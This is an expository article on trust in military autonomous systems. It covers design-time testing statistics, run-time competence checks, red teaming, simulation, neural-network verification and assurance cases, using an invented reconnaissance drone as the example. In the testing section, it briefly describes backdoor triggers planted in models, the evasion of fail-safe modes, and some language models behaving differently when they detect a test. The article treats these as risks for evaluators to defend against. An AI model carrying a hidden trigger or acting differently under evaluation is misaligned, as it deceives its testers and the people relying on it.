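# Trust in military autonomous systems: trustworthiness at design time and competence at run time

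## Two questions about trust in a military autonomous system

A military autonomous system is a machine or piece of software to which an armed force delegates certain decisions, within limits that people set. Examples include drones, ground robots, undersea vehicles and software that plans air operations. Unlike ordinary automation, which follows fixed rules, an autonomous system generates possible courses of action and selects among them using the information it has about the situation. Armed forces want that flexibility because it can speed up decisions and keep soldiers out of danger, but the people who approve, command and operate the system must make hard judgements about when to rely on it.

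This distinction comes from the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). The Board is a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, and its conclusions are not official policy. It called trust the core issue in any wider military use of autonomy. It asked designers to build systems that perform their missions in a trustworthy way. It also asked them to make sure that people, or other machines, can readily determine during use whether a system is operating reliably and within its "envelope of competence", and can act if it is not. The Board tied the first requirement to design time, which covers everything before a system, or a new version of one, enters service, from specification and building to testing and approval. It tied the second to run time, when the fielded system is operating. The Board called variations in trustworthiness at run time inevitable,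 however good the design.

The Defense Science Board's earlier report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), described the problem as commanders and operators not trusting autonomous functions to work as intended in all situations. It treated this mainly as an obstacle to adoption and recommended training to build trust. The 2016 description is better because no system works as intended in all situations, so an operator who withheld that kind of trust was not mistaken. Recent experience also gave operators in 2012 reason for doubt, because no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before its release to the field, and troops often first learned to use these systems in combat, in ways the developers had not foreseen.

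### Trust, trustworthiness and the envelope

A system's trustworthiness is how far it will do what people rely on it to do under stated conditions. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the system when something is at stake. Either can exist without the other, so the two words should not be used interchangeably.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard source on the human side, reviews research from several disciplines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is a behaviour, such as switching an autopilot on or leaving it on. Someone may trust a machine and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. An experimenter who counts how often operators accept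 a machine's advice is therefore measuring reliance, and the count may reflect their workload or self-confidence as much as their trust.

Researchers define trust in different ways. Lee and See noted that the most widely cited definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. In Lee and See's scheme, that is an intention, which is one step closer to behaviour. A military definition has to include the stakes. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, used the example of an unmanned ground vehicle trying to escape a pursuer through a road network, and defined trust as the operator's willingness to rely on the vehicle when the outcome of the mission is at stake. Israelsen calls any property or behaviour of the vehicle that affects this trust an assurance, such as a displayed probability that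 the escape plan will succeed. An assurance can raise or lower trust, and it can do so in the wrong direction, for example when a poor system displays high confidence.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's actual trustworthiness. Lee and See drew it as a diagonal line on a graph, with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Points above the line represent overtrust. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when their automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Points below the line represent undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust. Operators in paper mills, for instance, rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough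 checking, is one way people come to overtrust a system.

The same paper adds two refinements, resolution and functional specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust. Functional specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions and modes. For example, an operator might trust a drone's navigation but doubt its identification of targets. A person whose trust is right on average can still trust the system too much on one flight and too little on the next.

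A system's capability varies with conditions. Its envelope of competence is the set of conditions and tasks in which it performs reliably, whether or not anyone has written them down. Its declared envelope is the set for which the developer or the approving authority says people may use the system. The two can differ, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a reconnaissance drone recognises military vehicles in its camera images. Its developers tested it in daylight over dry ground, and the approving authority cleared it for those conditions, which are its declared envelope. Its real envelope, the conditions in which it actually works, might be different. The drone might work over wet fields under a bright overcast sky, but a commander would leave it unused there because nobody tested it in those conditions. It might also fail over dry ground in the last hour before sunset, which still counts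 as daylight under the rules, because long shadows distort outlines. An operator who followed the rules would then get wrong answers with no warning.

More careful paperwork would narrow the gap but not close it. The Defense Science Board said that operational boundaries depend on the situation, and warned that they may change and may violate the assumptions of the original design.

### What gets in the way

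Good engineering can give a system competence, reliability and integrity. The Board listed characteristics of human-machine teams that can undercut all three in the trust chapter of its 2016 study. It gave no measurements of how often each causes harm, so the list is best read as informed judgement.

The barrier it put at the top is that machines do not sense or reason as people do. A system may have sensors and data that its human teammates lack, and so start from different assumptions about its surroundings. It may also reason from that data in a way that is nothing like a person's. Suppose the drone's recognition software depends on the shadow a truck casts, while the operator looks at the wheels and the cab. The two agree on every sunny day, so the operator reasonably concludes that the drone is good at recognizing trucks. Then a cloudy day removes the shadow but leaves the wheels in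 plain view. The operator's own experience of looking at trucks gives no hint that this picture is difficult for the drone. Human intuition about which conditions are hard is therefore a weak guide to where a machine's envelope ends.

It would help if the machine could detect the problem itself, and the Board listed the lack of this ability as another barrier. The Board's term "self-awareness" covered functions ranging from reading a battery level to detecting that the system is operating outside its original design boundaries. The Board added awareness of the environment, which includes detecting ice on a wing, jammed communications and, more subtly, false satellite-positioning signals. The most demanding form of self-awareness is competence self-assessment, a system's own estimate of how likely it is to succeed at the current task in the current conditions. An ordinary image classifier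 labels any picture, including an out-of-distribution input, which is one unlike the data its developers used to train and test it. The Board also wanted the system to adapt flexibly to what it detects. The system or its operator needs a fallback, such as stopping, handing over control or narrowing what the system may do.

Four further properties concern what people can see and do:

- **Observability:** teammates can see the relevant facts about the system's present state.
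- **Predictability:** they get enough advance indication to anticipate its next actions.
- **Directability:** they can step in, and correct or stop it in time.
- **Auditability:** it keeps a tamper-proof and comprehensible record of the reasoning behind its actions, for use afterwards.

In practice, the two questions can have different answers. A drone that streams its video and labels to the operator is observable in one sense, but the operator may not know that it is about to leave a road and follow something else. A drone with an excellent record can still give a patrol a wrong label, and the patrol may act on it. As early as 2012, the Defense Science Board described it as an open question how a robot should communicate what it is doing and why in a way that improves trust. The board also asked for research into measuring users' trust directly.

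The Defense Science Board cited aircraft accidents to show why operators and autonomous systems need shared goals. In many of the commercial aircraft accidents of the 1990s that involved automation, the crew and the flight management computer had different goals. The crew might be trying to stay on the approach path to the runway while the computer was executing a go-around, the manoeuvre for breaking off a landing. Each was competent at its own task. Better training helps with this, and the Board thought that future systems might also need some representation of what the operator is trying to achieve. Good interfaces matter too, because pointing and clicking with a mouse can be too slow when the situation is urgent.

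Systems that learn in service blur the line between design time and run time. Verification and validation check that a system meets its specification and that the specification fits the use, but a system that changes with experience will, in the Board's words, "outgrow" the checks it passed at the start. One remedy the Board proposed was to supply a training history with the machine, which a new teammate could consult much as soldiers go by one another's service record and rank. Another was for people and machines to rehearse missions together. A training history is useful, but inferring present competence from past experience is less reliable for a machine than for a sergeant, because soldiers have a fair idea of what ten years of patrols teach a person and much less idea of what ten thousand images have taught a classifier.

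### Why an opponent makes it harder

A company that runs warehouse robots would also face most of these problems, but the Board named three advantages it has over the military. It can arrange the environment to suit the machine, by mapping the floor and keeping people out of the aisles, whereas a military unit generally has to operate in the environment it finds. It can give the easy parts of a job to machines and leave the hard parts to people, which may be impossible in contested territory. And it rarely faces an intelligent adversary trying to defeat the technology, although the Board acknowledged cyberspace as a notorious exception.

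The adversary matters most because an enemy can deliberately exploit the drone's weaknesses. Weather takes a drone outside its envelope by accident, and over a long enough period these accidents follow some pattern that testers can estimate. An enemy who wants to hide a column of trucks looks for the conditions in which recognition fails, then creates them with netting, mud, decoys or a move at dusk. If the drone learns in service, the enemy may also be able to "mis-train" it, as the Board put it, by presenting misleading circumstances. The Board pointed out that fail-safe and return-to-base modes can themselves be open to compromise, so an enemy who learns what triggers the drone's return can easily send it home.

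Experience up to 2012 provided little evidence about any of this because, as the Defense Science Board observed, most use of unmanned systems until then had been in benign threat environments with unchallenged air superiority. As a remedy, the Board in 2016 favoured red teaming, in which an independent group attacks a system as an adversary would, at every stage from concept to service. The Board conceded that this would not find every point of attack before deployment, and those the red team misses can be found only at run time, if at all.

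### The condition inside a test result

Suppose the developers report that the drone misses or mislabels 1% of vehicles. That rate applies to conditions like those of the test. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) made the same point about assurance in general in *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a series of workshops. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. They held that such an argument is useful only in its intended context, which includes the environment, the assumptions in the reasoning, and the faults and threats its makers considered. They wanted the makers to state what the argument does not guarantee and how sensitive it is to a change in context.

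Even when the conditions are stated with perfect honesty, nobody can establish at design time whether they will hold on a particular afternoon over a particular valley. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires extensive testing before fielding, but the results of any amount of testing apply only if those conditions hold.

A commander can reduce the risk by forbidding flights outside the tested conditions. But someone still has to check the light and the ground on the day, which is a crude run-time assessment. The order also doesn't help if the system works reliably in a narrower range of conditions than its declared envelope.

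A short formula shows how much depends on the condition:

P(fail) = P(in) × P(fail given in) + P(out) × P(fail given out)

P(in) is the share of use that falls inside the envelope, and P(out) is the rest. P(fail given in) and P(fail given out) are the failure rates inside and outside the envelope. Testing over dry ground in daylight gives an estimate of P(fail given in) but not of P(fail given out). It also cannot determine P(out), because that depends on where and when people later fly the drone.

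These numbers are invented for illustration. The drone fails on 1% of vehicles inside its envelope and 40% of those outside it. If 5% of use is outside the envelope, the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 3%. If 20% is outside, the rate is about 9%. The drone and its test report are the same in both cases. The table adds two variations on the second case.

| Case (invented numbers) | Failures inside the envelope | Failures outside the envelope | Total |
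|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of use outside | 0.95% | 2.0% | 2.95% |
| 20% of use outside | 0.8% | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| 20% outside, failure rate inside cut to 0.5% | 0.4% | 8.0% | 8.4% |
| 20% outside, a run-time check stops three quarters of outside use | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Halving the failure rate inside the envelope could take years of engineering and barely reduces the total, while a run-time check that catches three quarters of the cases outside the envelope cuts the total by more than two thirds. With the check, however, the drone gives no answer for 15% of all use, as shown in the last row. If the check also stopped a tenth of the good cases by mistake, the drone would give no answer for another 8%, and operators who lose that many useful answers may well switch the check off. The total in the last row is also correct only if stopping does no harm, which is not always true of an aircraft.

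The formula treats the envelope's border as sharp, but real performance usually declines gradually, as the drone's would between late afternoon and dusk. It also doesn't specify whether "in" refers to the declared envelope or the real one. If it means the declared envelope, anyone with a watch and a view of the ground can tell whether the drone is inside, but the 1% holds only to the extent that the day resembles the test days. If it means the real envelope, the failure rate inside is low almost by definition, but nobody knows where the border is. Run-time assessment then has to rely on indirect signs. The component that reads those signs is also designed, so it needs its own tests, and their results are conditional too.

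An enemy can also affect P(out), which the calculation treats as a rate that somebody could estimate from weather records and flight plans. For the vehicles that the enemy most wants to hide, P(out) is partly the enemy's choice and may approach 1. The failure rate for those vehicles is then 40%, or higher if the enemy has found the worst of the outside conditions. The commander could not tell this from the drone's overall average of 3% or 9%.

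## What testing before fielding can show

The number of trials developers run limits how strongly they can make a claim such as "the drone mislabels fewer than 1% of vehicles". They can run enough trials to support claims about everyday errors, but not about rare and catastrophic failures. Both kinds of claim also depend on assumptions about the conditions of use, and those assumptions tend to fail in war.

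### Counting trials without a failure

If a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p needs enough trials that a system as bad as p would get through them all no more than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

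n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 100, testers need 299 independent trials with no failures. They need 2,995 for a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. When the failure rate p is small, the number of trials is close to 3/p, so showing a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

Such a test often rejects systems that meet the requirement. A drone whose true failure rate is 0.5% of vehicles, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. Even a drone that fails on 0.1% of vehicles will fail the test about a quarter of the time. Testers can allow for this by permitting one failure, but they then need 473 trials to support the same claim.

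Test trials can easily fail to be independent. The drone's camera produces thousands of frames in a few minutes, but 300 frames of one parked truck amount to little more than a single trial, because whatever makes the first frame easy or hard also affects the rest. Testers should count different vehicles, in different places, on different days.

Developers can also fool themselves by restarting a test after a failure. Suppose the drone makes a mistake on the 140th vehicle, and they adjust the software and begin a new run. Even if none of their adjustments helps, a drone with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 22% chance of at least one clean run in five attempts. A test report that omits the failed runs is therefore misleading.

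### Failures too rare to test for

A reconnaissance unit could probably manage 299 trials. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered the other extreme, software that may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Such software has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. The expected wait for a single failure is more than 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is too few for a sound estimate.

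There is a reason for civil aviation's usual limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) noted in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this limit would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each of which adds to the risk.

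Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. The observer should give a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to the program running for another t hours without failing. After a thousand hours without a failure, the probability of another thousand without one is only one half.

Littlewood and Strigini showed that the developers' good record adds little to an observer's initial confidence in a system. If a development method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, and the observer had no prior view of it, the expected chance of success on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 6/7 after five successes. Such evidence is far too weak to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

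Engineers normally fix faults as they find them, and reliability growth models use the record of failures and fixes to estimate how reliable the program has become. These models work for modest reliability goals. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from tests of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose by a factor of about 3.7 between the 40th and 130th failures, while total running time rose by a factor of nearly 12. Testing first exposes the faults that cause failures most often, so each later fix takes more time and brings less improvement. Butler and Finelli applied a growth model to a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98% to below 0.1% as testers removed six bugs. Under the model, reaching the one-in-a-billion target required removing 23 bugs, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

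Systems that make few decisions are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a day needs only 1.3 years of testing to reach the same target, if testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. Some military planning software produces about one plan a day. However, a person has to judge whether each plan was right, which takes far longer than a tenth of a second, and Butler and Finelli warned that this step often takes up most of the test time.

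Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, was more hopeful in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that a team which merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is consistent with the 1993 results, which rule out measurement only at extreme levels of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the simple, conservative design that is safest against its own faults may be the easiest for an enemy to beat. Testers can measure the invented drone's error rate in recognising trucks, but not the chance that its flight software will crash it into a town.

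Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They started from the US rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do this. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million failure-free miles would be enough to support claims about those.

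A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* asked why anyone would use only 100 cars, and calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet that large consists of customers' cars, so the evidence arrives after the decision to release them. Few military systems exist in such numbers, and hardly any would run the same software for 14 years.

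### Where the assumptions fail in war

All these calculations assume that neither the system nor its use changes. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a December 2025 message in which Strigini repeated the point, saying that the inference from accident-free driving holds only if the car, its environment and the pattern of driving stay the same.

Test cases must therefore be a fair statistical sample of the inputs the system will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini reported that industrial teams had achieved this and that later experience had confirmed the teams' predictions. But Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate reliability in one environment from results in another. An army that tests on its own ranges in peacetime faces this problem. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter on practice in the US Department of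 the Air Force (DAF), treated it as certain that AI models in service will meet conditions missing from their training data and behave in unexpected ways.

The number of combinations of conditions grows too fast for testers to sample each one separately. Suppose they describe each trial of the drone by five levels of light, six kinds of ground, four kinds of weather, three altitudes, four viewing angles, ten types of vehicle and four degrees of concealment. Even these short lists give 57,600 combinations, and supporting a 1% claim for each one would take more than 17 million clean trials.

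Engineers can reduce the testing burden by choosing trials so that every pair of values, such as wet ground and a low viewing angle, occurs together at least once. This example needs at least 60 trials, because each of the ten vehicle types must be tested on each of the six kinds of ground, but a good plan need not be vastly larger. This method is an efficient way to find faults that two conditions cause together. It can easily miss a fault that requires three conditions, and one trial per pair is too few to give a useful estimate of a failure rate.

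Testers also cannot safely infer how a system will behave in untested conditions from its results in similar ones. A bridge that holds 50 tonnes will hold 40, but Littlewood and Strigini explained that software offers no such guarantee, because its failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. The drone's accuracy may well fall smoothly as the light fades, but a certain netting pattern at a certain angle could still make it fail at noon.

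An enemy can pick the conditions, so the drone's failure rate in the worst conditions matters more than its average failure rate. Completing 299 randomly chosen trials without a failure gives testers almost no information about that worst-case rate.

The hardest case for testing is a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model and that only a chosen trigger in the input sets off. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) warned that the best available test methods may not detect some of these attacks before the trigger appears. If the trigger is a symbol painted on a truck's roof, for example, testers won't know to include it. Some language models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so passing a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in service.

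The committee noted that much of the published research on attacks assumes the attacker has unimpeded access to the model, which ordinary protections on deployed Air Force systems would probably prevent. The researchers also measured their attacks and defences on benchmark datasets, which the committee considered inadequate for simulating attacks on operations. Benchmark results, whether they show that an attack succeeded or that a model resisted it, are therefore weak evidence of how a system would fare against a real enemy.

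### Simulation and red teams

The Defense Science Board concluded in 2016 that conventional testing could not cover all the inputs an autonomous system might meet. This gap matters most when the system loses its communications link, because nobody is then watching to correct it. The Board proposed running thousands of simulated cases and measuring performance statistically against the required standard. Real trials at "corner cases", the extremes of the system's range, would then show whether the system behaves as it did in simulation.

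Israel Aerospace Industries had already used the Gazebo robot simulator in this way, and the Board considered it an effective way to run many digital experiments. Simulation is particularly useful for conditions that are dangerous or expensive to stage, and it lets testers repeat a scene while changing one thing at a time. Running a million simulated trials removes almost all the statistical error, but the results still contain any error in the simulator itself.

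The drone example shows how hard that error is to measure. Suppose a simulator predicts that the drone will mislabel 2% of vehicles at dusk, and testers then try it on 30 real ones. If the drone mislabels nine, the simulator is plainly unreliable for dusk. If it mislabels none, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, so 30 trials are too few to confirm the 2% prediction.

Testers learn more from each flight if they recreate the scene in the simulator, with the same trucks, sun angle and ground, and check whether the drone makes the same mistakes on the same vehicles. Agreement on individual mistakes is better evidence of the simulator's accuracy than similar averages, but only for conditions close to those compared. A learned classifier may also respond to details of computer-generated images that no person would notice, so scenes that look realistic to testers may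 be easier or harder for the drone than real scenes.

A simulator also goes out of date. The Board found that some Defense Department programmes built models to size a system and compare alternatives, but didn't update them as the design changed. It recommended a consistent modelling strategy for the system's whole life, and wanted the Department to hold the full source of its models and data. Without the source, the Department would have to rely on the contractor's description of how the simulator models conditions such as dusk.

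Red teams deliberately search for failures. The Board wanted each team to know the system's mission and functions well. That knowledge makes a team far more efficient than random sampling at finding conditions that cause failure, such as a netting pattern that hides a truck. But finding a failure doesn't show how often it will occur, and a team may find none because the system is robust or because the team lacked imagination.

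The National Academies committee recommended that the Air Force test its systems against the threats its red teams uncover. It also noted that defences designed for known attacks do not work well against novel ones, and that making a system more robust to attack often appears to reduce its ordinary performance. If developers train the drone to see through netting, they need to check that it has not become worse at recognising trucks in the open.

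### Every update reopens the question

A fix changes the system that the developers tested. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. The only way they saw to gain high confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time without seeing the fix cause a failure.

This conflicts with how people maintain AI. The National Academies chapter describes a cycle in which developers monitor a model in service, collect the data on which it failed, retrain it and redeploy it, because conditions keep changing. If the invented drone's testers completed ten independent trials a day, the 299 trials would take a month. A team that released a new version every month would then spend all its time testing, even if no trial failed.

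The committee agreed with the Pentagon's operational test office that mission-critical and safety-critical systems should have a short operational test, or "mini-OT", before each substantive update enters service. Testers could run it in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the particular system. The committee expected the amount of testing to depend on the size of the change, so later versions would usually need less.

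Rerunning the old tests after a change is sensible for ordinary software in which an engineer has changed one module. This approach is harder to apply to a neural network because retraining can alter weights throughout the model, and a small addition to the training data may affect performance somewhere unexpected. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that engineers had no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software were. Rerunning the old tests will show whether the new version has lost an ability that those tests cover, which is useful, but it does not provide a new estimate of the failure rate.

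The Board had asked for software that developers could upgrade in increments without retesting the full system each time. It described a technique from the Navy's Aegis combat system, which runs a new function on a second processor beside the working one so that operators can see what the function would do before it controls anything. A new version of the drone's software could likewise label vehicles on real missions while the patrol relied on the old version. This would test the new version in the conditions of use, although someone would still have to find out what each vehicle was to check the labels.

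Software that keeps learning in service would need to be evaluated throughout its life. The Board called the Defense Department's methods inadequate for this, because there may be no single correct answer to test against and the software's answers change with experience. It suggested developing better methods in logistics, where experts can readily judge a supply plan and operators can return to the previous version if the new one behaves badly. Software that has to recognise an enemy who is trying to hide has neither advantage.

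### Who does the testing in the United States

The Defense Department traditionally separates developmental testing, which checks a system against its technical specification, from operational testing, in which representative users try it under realistic conditions. The Board thought such a strong separation did not suit adaptive software, which needs repeated rounds of testing and change with users involved from the start. The National Academies committee reached much the same conclusion seven years later.

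Testing is also harder because contractors build the systems and separate government organisations test them. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argued that this makes many test methods from AI research inadequate for defence programmes. For instance, a method that requires the training data is of little use to a government tester who receives only the finished model. Independent testing is still valuable, because developers have an interest in a good result.

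The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, heads the office at the centre of the system. *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023) described the Director as the Secretary of Defense's senior adviser on operational and live-fire testing. In 2016 the Board had asked the office to lead the development of new methods for software that learns. In 2023 the National Academies committee found that the office had an initial plan for testing AI but had not yet published formal guidance for the whole Department. The office also lacked the resources and expertise to carry out the plan, and some of the basic knowledge did not exist. One of its officials told the committee that the Department was "not where we need to be".

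In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. A smaller office can still set rules and review other people's tests, but developing new methods for testing AI requires specialists, and the committee had already described a shortage of them before the cut.

Better tools can partly make up for a shortage of people. For Project Maven, an early Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse imagery, one developer built a test system that compared models on data their makers had not seen and cut the time needed to evaluate a model from months to hours. But the committee found that such tools mainly measured a model's accuracy in isolation, and chiefly in computer vision. They could help determine whether the drone recognises trucks, but not whether a patrol that receives its labels makes better decisions.

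### A measured map of performance

A single pass mark leaves out most of the results of a test programme. A report is more useful if it divides the test conditions into cells and records the evidence for each, as in this invented extract for the drone.

| Conditions (invented results) | Vehicles tried | Mistakes | Failure rate, upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midday, dry ground | 299 | 0 | 1% |
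| Midday, wet ground | 59 | 0 | 5% |
| Last hour before sunset, dry ground | 30 | 9 | 47% |
| Last hour before sunset, wet ground | 0 | – | No limit |

The drone has made no mistakes over wet ground, but there is less evidence for wet ground than for dry, so a commander who needs an error rate below 1% should not yet rely on it there. The hour before sunset is a known weakness. The error rate for the last row is unknown, and the testers should not guess it from the rows above. An average over all 388 vehicles would be about 2%, but it would not show that every mistake came in the hour before sunset.

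The map also shows where the next trials would be most valuable, and testers can revise it after each update. Because it reveals the drone's weaknesses, it needs protection. The Board warned that an adversary must not obtain the data from modelling and field tests.

A run-time check needs such a map to identify the conditions that should cause concern, and a person or machine must be able to recognise those conditions during the flight. A clock and a position are enough to identify the last hour before sunset, and a camera or a recent weather report may reveal wet ground. But if the map shows that the drone fails on trucks under a certain kind of netting, the check has to detect the netting, which the enemy chose because it is hard to see.

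## Proofs and assurance cases

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system's output has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Tests, by contrast, cover only the inputs that testers tried. If X is the set of inputs, f(x) is the output for input x and P is the property, the proof establishes:

for every x in X, P(x, f(x)) is true

A proof that a system has property P for every input in a set X does not depend on the number of trials, and it covers rare inputs in X as firmly as common ones. It does not cover inputs outside X, and it is useful only if P describes what people want from the system.

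### Proving a property of a neural network

The best-known early example is *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017), which studied ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system uses the distance, direction, heading and speed of an approaching aircraft to advise its own aircraft whether to turn, and if so, which way and how strongly. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, and were exploring a set of 45 small neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give wrong advice in situations that fall between the simulated ones, however many are run.

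Each network has 300 units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. Once it is known which of the two every unit does, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve easily. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that these either-or choices make the search grow exponentially. The Reluplex program looks for an input in X that violates P, and makes each choice only when it can't proceed without it. Often, settling about 10% of the units fixed all the others. If the search ends without finding a violation, the property holds. Any violation it finds gives engineers a specific input to examine.

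The researchers checked ten properties. Two stated that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead, and both held on all 42 networks checked. Another property took about four and a half days of computing time to prove on 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on four others. One check found an input for which a network's output differed from the original table. The developers planned to fix this fault by retraining.

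Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks are designed to favour repeating their previous advice. The mistake was in the property. A proof can show that a system meets its specification, but people still have to decide whether the specification is right.

### How large and realistic the networks had become by 2026

Researchers have held an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reported 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) ranked 13 programs on 30 sets. The 2026 problems still included the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each. The largest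 network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million. The winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample.

That success rate is weak evidence about the invented drone, because the entrants vote on which problems go into the main track and the proposers often simplify the problems they submit. Only 18 of the questions are about VGG-16, and that problem set dates from 2022. The two vision transformers, which use the architecture behind most recent AI, have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of images correctly. The object detector is a much reduced version of a standard one, and its images are 52 pixels wide.

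The proofs about images are also narrow. Most concern local robustness, which means that changing any or all of the pixels in a particular picture by up to a small amount ε does not change its label. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, ε is often one or two steps, which a person would not notice. One set of problems concerns a robot's moving camera, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, much less than a drone's camera moves between frames.

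Developers can train a network to make such proofs easier. One of the competition's classifiers for small photographs was right on 83.5% of test images, and the verifier could prove that it stayed right under all changes of up to two steps on 66.0%. A network trained for changes of up to eight steps was right on only 57.2% and provably stayed right under all such changes on 35.5%.

The verification programs also make mistakes. The fourth-placed program in the main track gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The runner-up had none on record, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers want every program to eventually supply a proof that others can check, which would make it matter much less who or what wrote the program.

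### Why nobody can prove that a drone recognises a tank

The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can easily write down "the other aircraft is directly ahead". The drone's input is a grid of pixel values. To prove that it labels every tank correctly, an engineer would have to define the set of all pixel grids that show a tank, including distant, muddy and half-hidden ones. Nobody knows how to write that definition. Anyone who did could use it to recognise tanks without training a classifier. Topcu and colleagues called the lack of unambiguous requirements a significant bottleneck for verifying autonomous systems.

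A proof of local robustness avoids this problem by starting from a picture that a person has labelled. It covers that picture and variants that look the same to a person. It doesn't cover a different tank, the same tank an hour later with a longer shadow, or a tank under netting, which changes thousands of pixels by far more than two steps. A network can also be robustly wrong, labelling a tank "truck" in the original picture and in every variant the proof covers.

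Proof is better suited to the parts of the drone whose inputs have a plain physical meaning. For example, engineers might prove that the flight software never commands a descent below a set height, assuming the altimeter is accurate. Someone has to keep track of that assumption.

### Building an assurance case

An assurance case combines proofs, tests and assumptions in one argument. It is useful for learned components because the usual certification measures reveal little about them. Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues pointed out in *Panel Summaries and Notes* (2019) that a single test can run all of a neural network's code, which meets the traditional coverage requirement but shows almost nothing about whether the network classifies its inputs correctly. They suggested tailoring the assurance case to each autonomous system, since each may have a different design.

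The developers begin with a claim, such as "At midday over dry ground, a patrol may use the drone's labels to decide which vehicles to inspect first." The argument explains why this claim follows from simpler ones. In this example, the simpler claims are that the drone mislabels fewer than 1% of vehicles in those conditions, and that a wrong label does little harm because the patrol looks at each vehicle before acting.

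Each simpler claim needs evidence. The developers have the 299 clean trials as evidence for the error rate, and they might have records of exercises as evidence for the patrol's behaviour. The evidence supports each claim only under certain assumptions, for example that vehicles in the field look like those in the trials.

A defeater is a reason why the claim might be false or the argument might fail even though the evidence is sound. For instance, all 299 vehicles may have belonged to the drone's own army. The developers can answer this by testing the drone on foreign vehicles, or they can narrow the claim. Another defeater, which the trials of the drone's camera do not address, is that patrols may stop checking labels after seeing a few hundred correct ones.

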